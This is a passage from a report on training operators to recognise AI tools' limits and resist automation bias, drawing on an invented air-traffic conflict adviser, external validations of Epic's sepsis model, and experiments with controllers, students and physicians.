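If there is no mark, the chance of a conflict falls to about 1 in 9,900. This is strong evidence, but a miss is probably more likely where the adviser lacks information or was trained on few examples. If the developer's tests can support it, a statement like "it misses conflicts when an aircraft levels off unexpectedly" is therefore more useful to a controller than "it misses one in twenty".

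Controllers should also know that somebody chose the threshold. If the provider raised it so that the adviser caught 80% of conflicts and wrongly marked only 0.1% of harmless pairs, the adviser would produce 16 true marks and 10 false ones. A mark would be right 62% of the time, but the adviser would miss four conflicts instead of one. Controllers who ask for fewer false alarms, as those in the SafeOPS workshops did, should be told that raising the threshold also means missing more conflicts.

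### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a formula that weights each measurement and converts the total into a risk score. Epic built it from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the encounters came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

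Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This measure is the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published the first widely noticed outside test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019 and reported an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were correct. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

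Epic responded that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses better, Healthcare IT News reported. That was true, but the tool already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have made it miss more.

The deeper disagreement was over what the model should predict. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis differently. Another outside study, by Cull and colleagues, supports this reading. It also defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and, as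 Dutta and colleagues report, got an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's own range.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the sepsis model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, cutting off its predictions at different moments. With every prediction up to discharge included, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only those made before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment. Some of the fall may reflect thinner records early in a stay. Still, much of the model's information evidently came from the orders of the clinicians it was meant to warn. A nurse who knew only that the score measured "sepsis risk" could have taken it as independent confirmation of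 a colleague's suspicion, when it reflected that suspicion.

Later work has confirmed that version 1 performed worse outside the vendor's tests. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also scored below the company's figures. However, a vendor's figures can hold up elsewhere. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, scored 0.79 against the vendor's 0.80.

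Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, including Michigan.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUROC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
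| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The 2021 results therefore no longer describe Epic's current model, but they are still relevant to hospitals using version 1. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Version 2 has also largely overcome version 1's worst limit, its dependence on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Using the definition of sepsis that the model was trained on, Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop in AUROC when they counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they moved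 the cutoff to the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they begin to worry, so some dependence may remain.

The remaining limits mostly vary by hospital and unit. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. If each site used its own threshold, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, and a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn what the score meant. The model also worked better in emergency departments than in intensive care, where nearly all patients are very ill and harder to rank by risk. In the Massachusetts hospitals, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

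In these hospitals too, the share of correct alerts depended on how common the condition was. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Ohio, with an AUROC of 0.92, but only 20% of the patients it flagged there had sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUROC was 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. Across the four systems, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed in the next 12 hours.

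Both studies measured how well version 2 predicts sepsis, not whether it saves lives. The four health systems were already using it, which could have changed when clinicians ordered cultures and therefore which patients counted as having sepsis. The studies still give trainers information that was missing in 2018, including the local threshold, the share of alerts that are real, the wards where the score is weakest and the gap in the first hour. A hospital can teach these details only if it has measured them for its own patients.

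### How UK controllers learn their tools' weaknesses

Controllers have long had to find such things out for themselves. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two UK operations rooms and trainee simulator sessions, and talked to 12 controllers and to instructors at a training college. The tools were conventional aids, including one that predicts conflicts, not the AI agents that the wider research project is developing.

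One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool pointed out "were never conflicts", so the skill lay in weeding those out. Another considered about 90% of what a tool did "spot on" but knew of situations that called for caution: "I've been caught out here before." The two remarks are compatible, since the invented adviser is right about 99.5% of pairs even though nearly three-quarters of the conflicts it marks are false.

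Procter and Rouncefield describe "contours" of trust, meaning that controllers trust a tool more in some regions and less in others. Controllers learn these contours partly from their own experience and partly from their watch, the group that shares a shift pattern. Members swap tips and observe how colleagues use the equipment. Watches also differ in how they interpret information and use their tools, so what a controller knows about a tool may depend on which watch they belong to.

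A follow-up paper by Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, distinguishes the resources controllers draw on. They remember cases in which a tool needed checking, or have heard of them from colleagues. They have some understanding of how the tool works, and they compare it with their other tools when in doubt. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone.

Controllers judge one another in much the same way. They leave more unsaid with a familiar, experienced colleague and use shortcuts that move aircraft through faster. When working with a newly qualified one, they state their intentions explicitly and work more formally, relying on the licence as proof of basic competence. A new AI tool is like a newly qualified colleague, except that nobody can yet say what its equivalent of a licence guarantees.

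Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly reliable, as long as controllers can recognise when to doubt it. This is persuasive for the tools they studied, but the studies are small and use observation and interviews. They do not test whether controllers' beliefs about their tools are correct, and controllers on a watch can teach each other false rules as easily as true ones.

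Informal learning may also work less well with a machine-learning tool. Seeing a rule-based tool fail once is a good guide to when it will fail again, but a fitted model may handle two conflicts that look alike to a controller quite differently. Controllers also learn about some errors much faster than others. With the adviser's figures, they would meet about 50 false alarms for each missed conflict, so they would soon have plenty of advice to share about which marks to ignore, but little about misses. Informal learning alone could therefore make controllers discount the marks without making them more careful about unmarked pairs.

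Formal training should therefore concentrate on misses. The provider can also collect what the watches have learned, check it against recorded traffic and teach what the recordings support. In their 2026 paper, Procter and Rouncefield recommend both training on the strengths and limits of AI agents and continuous monitoring that the organisation can learn from.

### Limits the developer does not know

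A course can only list the limits that someone has found, but road-safety engineers also plan for those no one has found yet. ISO's 2021 draft of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has one chapter on evaluating known hazardous scenarios and another on unknown ones, including how to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes methods of searching for unknown scenarios, such as injecting errors into a car's perception system. One method relied on simulated rainfall, which may not reproduce every effect of real rain.

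An error that nobody foresaw can still count as predictable under the definition if someone with the right information could have foreseen it. Anyone who knew that Epic had timed the onset of sepsis from the clinician's response, and that the model used clinicians' orders as inputs, could have suspected that version 1 would be weak before clinicians responded. The hospitals needed those two facts more than a longer list of errors. A deployer should therefore ask the developer how it labelled its training cases and what inputs the model uses, as well as what weaknesses are known.

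Other limits appear only when conditions change after a model is trained. In early 2020, hospitals using Epic's sepsis model began treating patients with Covid-19, a disease absent from its training data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid patient. The share of patients who triggered alerts each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts grew by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

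The nurses could see that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate, and the researchers did not measure accuracy either. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the alerts may have been right. Pausing was still reasonable, since staff could not handle the number of alerts and the hospital's response to an alert may have been wrong for a viral disease.

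No syllabus in 2019 could have included Covid-19, but operators can still learn that the list of limits is incomplete, that a sudden change in the number of alerts is worth reporting even without a diagnosis, and who has the authority to switch the tool off. An increase in misses is harder to notice. A single controller might see one missed conflict in months, while a provider that compares the adviser's marks with recorded traffic across all its sectors could see a pattern in weeks, so training operators cannot replace this kind of monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes overseeing single outputs in real time from monitoring a system's behaviour over many cases.

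### General-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It accepts almost any written input and can respond on almost any topic, so it has no obvious operational design domain, and an instructor could not work through a list of all its errors.

How serious this is depends on the job. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use language models to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes. This could remove one limit of Epic's model, which cannot read those notes. It could also add new errors, for instance if the language model read "no sign of infection" as a sign of infection. But the output is still a risk score, so a hospital can count the false alarms and misses as before.

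Limits are much harder to specify for a tool that writes free text. Suppose a controller coming on shift asks a language model to summarise the last two hours in the sector. The summary might leave out a closed route, give one aircraft's altitude to another or include a restriction that nobody imposed, all in the same fluent prose. An instructor can teach these kinds of error but can't tell controllers which summaries will contain them, as they could with a conflict adviser that doesn't account for storms. The provider could keep the wording of the request and the model version the same, test them on a thousand past shifts and publish the error rates. Those rates would apply only to that use, and controllers could infer little from them about the answers to questions they typed in themselves.

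Gaube and colleagues argue that the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI systems, including the large models that developers adapt to many tasks, make it hard to identify the abilities operators need. They also note that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can recognise them and whether an effective intervention is available. For language models, this suggests teaching operators how to check the model's work on each permitted task, instead of teaching a list of weaknesses.

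A controller can check a restriction that appears in the summary by looking up one entry in the log, but has to read the whole log to find one that the summary left out, so the summary saves no time. Rather than train controllers to find omissions, the provider would do better to use language models only for tasks where an omission does little harm or where a conventional program can check for omissions.

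## Whether training changes how people rely on a tool

A course can improve operators' knowledge of a tool's limits without improving their ability to notice and respond when it fails. A controller may have learned, for example, that the conflict adviser tends to miss aircraft that level off unexpectedly. When it misses one, the controller still has to notice, perhaps during a run of radio calls, and then turn an aircraft while there is room. A written test would not show whether the controller can do this, because it measures only knowledge.

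Automation bias can also lead a controller to overlook a conflict that the adviser did not mark, or to accept a bad turn that it proposed. Training that reduces one of these errors can leave the other unchanged.

### Telling people that the tool makes mistakes

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on conventional automation, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this half that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

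Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. They relied on the aid too much even though they remembered the warning and underestimated how often the aid worked. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

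The aid was still worth having, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions followed. This is a reason to teach controllers explicitly that the adviser's designers expect them to keep scanning the whole sector, although the correlations don't prove that the feeling caused the errors.

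A second experiment tested whether better instructions would help. Skitka divided 144 students into 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, and gave them one of three briefings. The first said they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and the second said they must. The third also said they must, but added that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described both kinds of error and explained how to avoid each. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

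| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

With the explanation, students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than with the first briefing. Neither the order to check nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference on its own. None of the briefings reduced missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. The explanation probably helped only with wrong instructions because these appear on the screen and can remind someone of the briefing, while a missed event gives no such reminder.

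Having a second person did not help either, a result Skitka also published in a journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (2000). This matters because a provider might count on the planner to catch what the executive controller and the adviser both miss. The comparison is imperfect, because the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and neither student had a professional's training. However, a parallel NASA study of two-person crews of real pilots also found automation bias, though it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

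### Letting people see the tool fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, tried showing people the failures instead of only describing them. Their study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, again with conventional automation. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds.

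The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. All the students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. The researchers then warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly during training for one group. For the other, it failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten training faults, and every 20 minutes an experimenter gave the students feedback on what they had detected.

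In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The students who had seen misses also checked the system more often while the aid was quiet, making 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

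When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared, at 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from a single real failure what the second had learned in training. In air traffic control, such a failure could cause a collision, so it is much better for controllers to experience their first failure in a simulator.

The training did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, the other kind of error. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People evidently, and sensibly, learn to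 distrust the particular function that failed, so a simulator course in which the conflict adviser only proposes bad turns would probably not prepare controllers for conflicts it misses.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied wrong diagnoses more closely in a larger experiment. They tested 88 engineering students on a later version of the same simulation. All the students had to pass a test of handling faults without the aid, and all were warned to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid later gave every student a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones.

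| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, an earlier failure cut the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. Nearly all of the difference came from students who saw the second failure soon after the first. When 20 correct diagnoses came in between, 2 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 who had not seen an earlier failure. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit lasts. The longest sessions ran for about two hours, whereas a controller might go months between training and the adviser's next serious mistake.

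Other results are more encouraging about how long the effect lasts. Students' trust fell sharply after the aid's first failure and partly recovered as the aid worked well again, but they did not check less as their trust returned. Over the two hours, students who had seen a failure looked at 97% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others, and took no longer to decide.

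Yet five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that would have exposed it. When the researchers questioned them straight afterwards, four of the five seemed not to have fully taken in what they had seen. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this "looking-but-not-seeing" and distinguish it from cases where people take in the contradictory reading but believe the aid anyway. An instructor who only watches whether trainees open the right readings would miss both problems, but would catch them by asking, "What did you see there, and does it fit the aid's diagnosis?"

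Mozannar and colleagues (2023) developed software that automates some of this teaching for machine-learning models. It looks for groups of cases in which a person relies on a model too much or too little, describes each group in words, and lets the person practise on examples with feedback. The training made people more accurate at spotting traffic lights in blurred images, but it worked less well when they answered general questions with help from a language model. This may be because the language model's errors could turn up anywhere, whereas the image model had stable weaknesses that could be described.

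### Doctors who have taken an AI course

General AI literacy courses are easier to provide than simulator sessions because they do not depend on a particular tool. One of the clearest tests of doctors who had taken such a course is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

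Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. One group received the recommendations unchanged, while the other received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

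The physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). Because only half of the cases contained errors, the loss in the cases with errors may have been about twice as large. Physicians who received flawed advice also had a correct first-choice diagnosis in fewer cases, 76.1% compared with 90.5% for the other group.

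The trial shows that doctors with 20 hours of AI training can still be misled, but not that the training was useless. Both groups had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap could come from good advice raising one group's scores, as well as bad advice lowering the other's. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial with 60 doctors, recruited only people with AI training, so it cannot isolate the effect of a course either.

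A later trial suggests that trained doctors benefit from help while they are making a diagnosis. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation, with the ratings produced by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

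The researchers tested the cues together, so it is unclear how much the general accuracy figure contributed. The case-by-case light has the more obvious mechanism, because it shows a doctor which recommendation to doubt, but the data don't establish that it mattered more. The light is also another automated aid. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, a green light could make a doctor less likely to catch it, and training would then have to cover the light's limits too.

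Knowing their job well seems to help people resist bad advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

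| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports an even stronger protective effect of radiology training, with an odds ratio of 0.09, among 20 residents at two stages of training. The residents judged written cases instead of real images, and the estimate needs confirmation in a larger group. Both studies suggest that an operator's skill at the underlying task helps protect against a tool's errors, which makes any loss of that skill more worrying.

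### The case that instruction is not enough

The best-known sceptical statement is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this.

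The experiments support the claim that training cannot prevent these errors if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people still overlooked a fault or followed a wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail. But if the claim means that training makes no useful difference, the Berlin experiments, which Manzey himself helped to run, contradict it. A fall from 80% to 18% in the share of people who overlook a first missed alarm would matter a great deal in a control room, if training had the same effect there.

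Endsley (2023) gives a different reason for doubt in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. People who supervise automation tend to lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The more reliable the automation is and the more it does, the less ready they are to take over. Telling them to pay more attention when they lose track works only if they can tell that they have lost track, and often they cannot. Endsley cites a review of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's actual and perceived awareness.

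In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley also cites, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot system improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported greater complacency. The same driver could experience both, looking around more at some moments and paying less attention at others. Such a driver would find it hard to know when to start checking more carefully.

Endsley adds that people readily form wrong ideas of how an AI system works and resist correcting them. Endsley still recommends training, along with changes to the tool and the job. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) slide that lists Endsley as its contact, gives more weight to design. It recommends four measures, none of them training: showing what the AI is doing in real time, exposing and avoiding its biases, providing a safe fallback, and testing people and AI together.

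This argument is weaker for a conflict adviser than for Patriot, because controllers still handle the traffic themselves. It would be stronger if the provider used the adviser to raise the sector's traffic limit, because controllers would then have less time for checking, and classroom training could not restore that time.

There is also little evidence that more time solves the problem. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and other references at hand, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. Students in the Berlin simulation who had seen a failure checked more readings without taking longer. People need time to check, but they also need to know what to check and to take in what they find.

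These experiments are weakest at measuring whether people act in time. Both tasks had deadlines, since Skitka's gauges returned to normal after ten seconds and Bahner's students had to acknowledge a missed fault before a reading went far out of range. But the responses were only a button press and a mouse click. A controller who spots a missed conflict has to choose which aircraft to turn, get through on a busy frequency, listen to the pilot read the instruction back and wait for the aircraft to respond. Training could help controllers notice more conflicts but still leave them too slow to resolve those with little time left.

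### Practice without the tool

An operator who uses a tool every day may also get worse at working without it. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial automation, pointed out that operators usually have to take over manually when something has already gone wrong. They then need to be "more rather than less skilled" than average, but years of automated operation have given them little practice.

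The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied examinations that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

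Critics have offered other explanations for the fall. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused it. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have found fewer growths. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have got used to waiting for the tool to mark a polyp and searched less actively when it was off.

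This distinction matters for training because a doctor who has stopped searching actively might recover after a reminder and a few supervised sessions, while one who can no longer recognise a subtle growth would need much more practice. The study cannot distinguish between the two. Other deployers could still follow its example and measure how well their staff perform without the tool before and after its introduction. Before switching the adviser on, a provider would need to record how far in advance controllers detect conflicts unaided, because it cannot collect that baseline later.

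How much work a tool takes over may also matter. In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues tested three versions of the life-support aid on 56 students. One version only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. All three improved performance when they worked, but students had trouble returning to manual control only with the third. The experiment was too short to show skills fading over months or years, but it suggests that controllers would need more manual practice if an adviser sent instructions to aircraft after one click than if it left them to speak to the pilot.

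Endsley notes that relatively little research has examined how AI affects the skills people need, and recommends training that covers both the manual task and work with the AI. The aviation regulator EASA also has an objective on de-skilling. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry's *Training Challenges in Human–AI Teaming* (2026) proposes deliberate practice to preserve pilots' skills, along with simulator scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Pilots would practise saying aloud that they are unsure and explaining how the AI's output differs from what they expected. The paper bases this proposal on qualitative analysis and did not test whether such training works.

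Refresher sessions with the adviser switched off could give controllers practice in finding conflicts and show the provider whether controllers are becoming slower or missing more conflicts. IFATCA's recommendation to practise automation failures at least once a year is a reasonable starting point, but the interval should depend on the results. If controllers' unaided performance has dropped after six months, they need sessions more than once a year.

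### Choosing training for the conflict adviser

The case for each form of training depends on which outcome a provider wants to improve.

| Form of training | Outcome with some support | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that the tool can fail | Knowing the limit | People who knew it still missed events and followed wrong instructions |
| Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it | Noticing wrong advice | No effect on problems the tool failed to flag |
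| Practising with failures, with feedback | Noticing the kind of failure practised | Little carry-over to other kinds, and no test beyond the same day |
| A general course in AI literacy | Probably knowing common limits | The trials in doctors had no untrained group |
| Practising without the tool | Keeping the skill needed to notice and act | Good reasons to expect a benefit, but little direct evidence with AI |

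A provider should therefore keep the general lesson short and spend most of the time in the simulator. Controllers need to experience missed conflicts, false marks and bad proposals separately, because practice with one may not help with the others. The instructor should give feedback soon after each failure. Some failures should occur when the radio frequency is busy, so that controllers practise resolving a late conflict as well as spotting it.

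The provider should then test the same controllers several weeks later with failures they have not seen before. For each failure, the provider should record whether the controller noticed, what they did and how much separation was left when the aircraft began to turn. If most controllers can describe the adviser's limits but still overlook its misses, another lecture is unlikely to help. The provider should change the exercises, the display or the amount of traffic it expects each controller to handle.

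## Designing the training while the system is being built

If controllers still overlook the adviser's misses after training, the provider can change the display or lower the traffic limit, but only if it finds out early enough. Once the regulator has approved the software, a new display needs new tests and another approval, and a lower traffic limit breaks any promise of more capacity the provider has already made to airlines. By then only the course is still easy to change, so the provider responds to every problem with more training.

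Training is best designed alongside the system because every design rests on assumptions about operators, and some of them will be false. Suppose the adviser's designers expect controllers to check each proposed turn against other traffic in 20 seconds. With 30 proposals in a busy hour, the checks would take 10 minutes. An instructor then times controllers on an early prototype and finds that each check takes 40 seconds, because the screen doesn't show which other aircraft the turn would affect. The checks would therefore take 20 minutes of an hour in which the controller is also talking to pilots.

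Practice might cut each check to 30 seconds, which still adds up to 15 minutes. Drawing the nearest third aircraft on the screen might cut each check to 10 seconds. The developer can easily make that change a year before release. With only a month left, the provider will probably choose practice, although it helps less and every new controller will need it too.

Assumptions about what controllers know are harder to check by timing a task. The designers may assume that controllers won't treat an unmarked pair as safe, while an instructor at the control centre knows that controllers learned to do exactly that from the old displays.

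The EU regulation on air traffic management defines a functional system as a combination of "procedures, human resources and equipment", as EASA notes in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper on AI (March 2024). The authority approves a change to that system as a whole. By this definition, the system is incomplete until the controllers are trained, even if its conflict adviser is finished.

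### A training needs analysis for the conflict adviser

A training needs analysis starts with the tasks people will have to do and identifies what they must learn to do them. This keeps out subjects that merely sound relevant and gives designers and trainers something specific to argue about. The table shows what each group would pass to the other for the invented adviser.

| Step | Designers tell trainers | Trainers tell designers |
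|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | Who will use the adviser, for what, and in which traffic | Where real shifts differ from the description |
| Tasks | How each task divides between the adviser and the two controllers | Which tasks have no owner, and how long each one takes |
| Competences | What knowledge and skill each task presupposes | Which gaps a course can close and which it can't |
| Syllabus | The target distance, inputs, threshold and known limits | Which features instructors struggle to explain |
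| Simulator scenarios | Recorded misses, false marks and bad proposals | Which errors controllers overlook even after practice |
| Trial | A fixed version of the adviser, with logs | Results for each type of failure, and requests for changes |
| Release | The final version and its list of limits | Who has passed, and what must stay unchanged |

The concept of operations is a document describing how people will use the system. EASA wants it to cover the users, their tasks, the operating limits and a set of scenarios, including some in which the AI does not perform as expected. The adviser's designers might write theirs assuming that an executive controller and a planner are both on duty. An instructor would ask what happens if one person does both jobs at night. The designers can then adapt the adviser to a single controller or rule out that use, and either decision changes the training course.

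Next, the team breaks the work into tasks. To deal with a marked pair, the controller has to notice the mark, judge whether the conflict is real, check the proposal against other traffic and pilots' requests, and then accept, change or ignore it. The controller then makes the radio call and watches the aircraft turn.

A task list based on the software's functions would leave out the most important task, which is finding the conflicts that the adviser doesn't mark. No function corresponds to that task, and nothing on the screen prompts the controller to do it. Trainers are more likely to notice the omission because they start from the controller's duties.

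For each task, the team then describes the required competence in terms an examiner can observe. For unmarked conflicts, the controller must know that the adviser tends to miss aircraft that level off unexpectedly, and be able to keep scanning climbing and descending traffic while the marks draw attention elsewhere. The standard might be to spot an unmarked conflict at least four minutes before the aircraft would lose separation. At that point, two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each would be about 60 nautical miles farther apart than the minimum distance.

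Controllers already know how to scan, so they need training only in how scanning changes when they use the adviser. Some changes will be too large for a course to teach. For example, if the design requires a controller to watch an almost perfect system for hours and catch its one mistake, the trainers should ask the designers to change the task.

Writing the syllabus is another test of the design. If an instructor needs 20 minutes to explain one symbol, the symbol is probably badly designed. Instructors also need figures that only the developer has, such as the share of marks that are correct at the chosen threshold.

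The simulator scenarios should come from errors found in testing. Suppose the developer runs the adviser on recorded traffic containing 400 conflicts, and it misses 20. Eleven of the misses involved an aircraft that levelled off unexpectedly, five occurred while a military area was active, and four have no obvious pattern. The instructors could turn three cases from the first group, two from the second and one from the third into exercises. They would include the unexplained case so that controllers don't assume every miss has a known cause. They should keep other cases back for the final test. The controller on duty resolved each recorded conflict, so the instructors also have to remove that controller's instructions from the simulation, or the aircraft will turn away without the trainee doing anything.

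The trial tests the adviser and the draft course together. The participants should be ordinary controllers, since those who helped design the adviser know too much about it. Suppose after the course, ten of twelve controllers catch an unmarked conflict in time, but only four notice that a proposed turn brings a third aircraft too close. The team could add exercises on checking for a third aircraft, but the size of the gap suggests a problem with the display. The team should agree before the trial on what result would count as a failure, or it will be tempted to accept any result.

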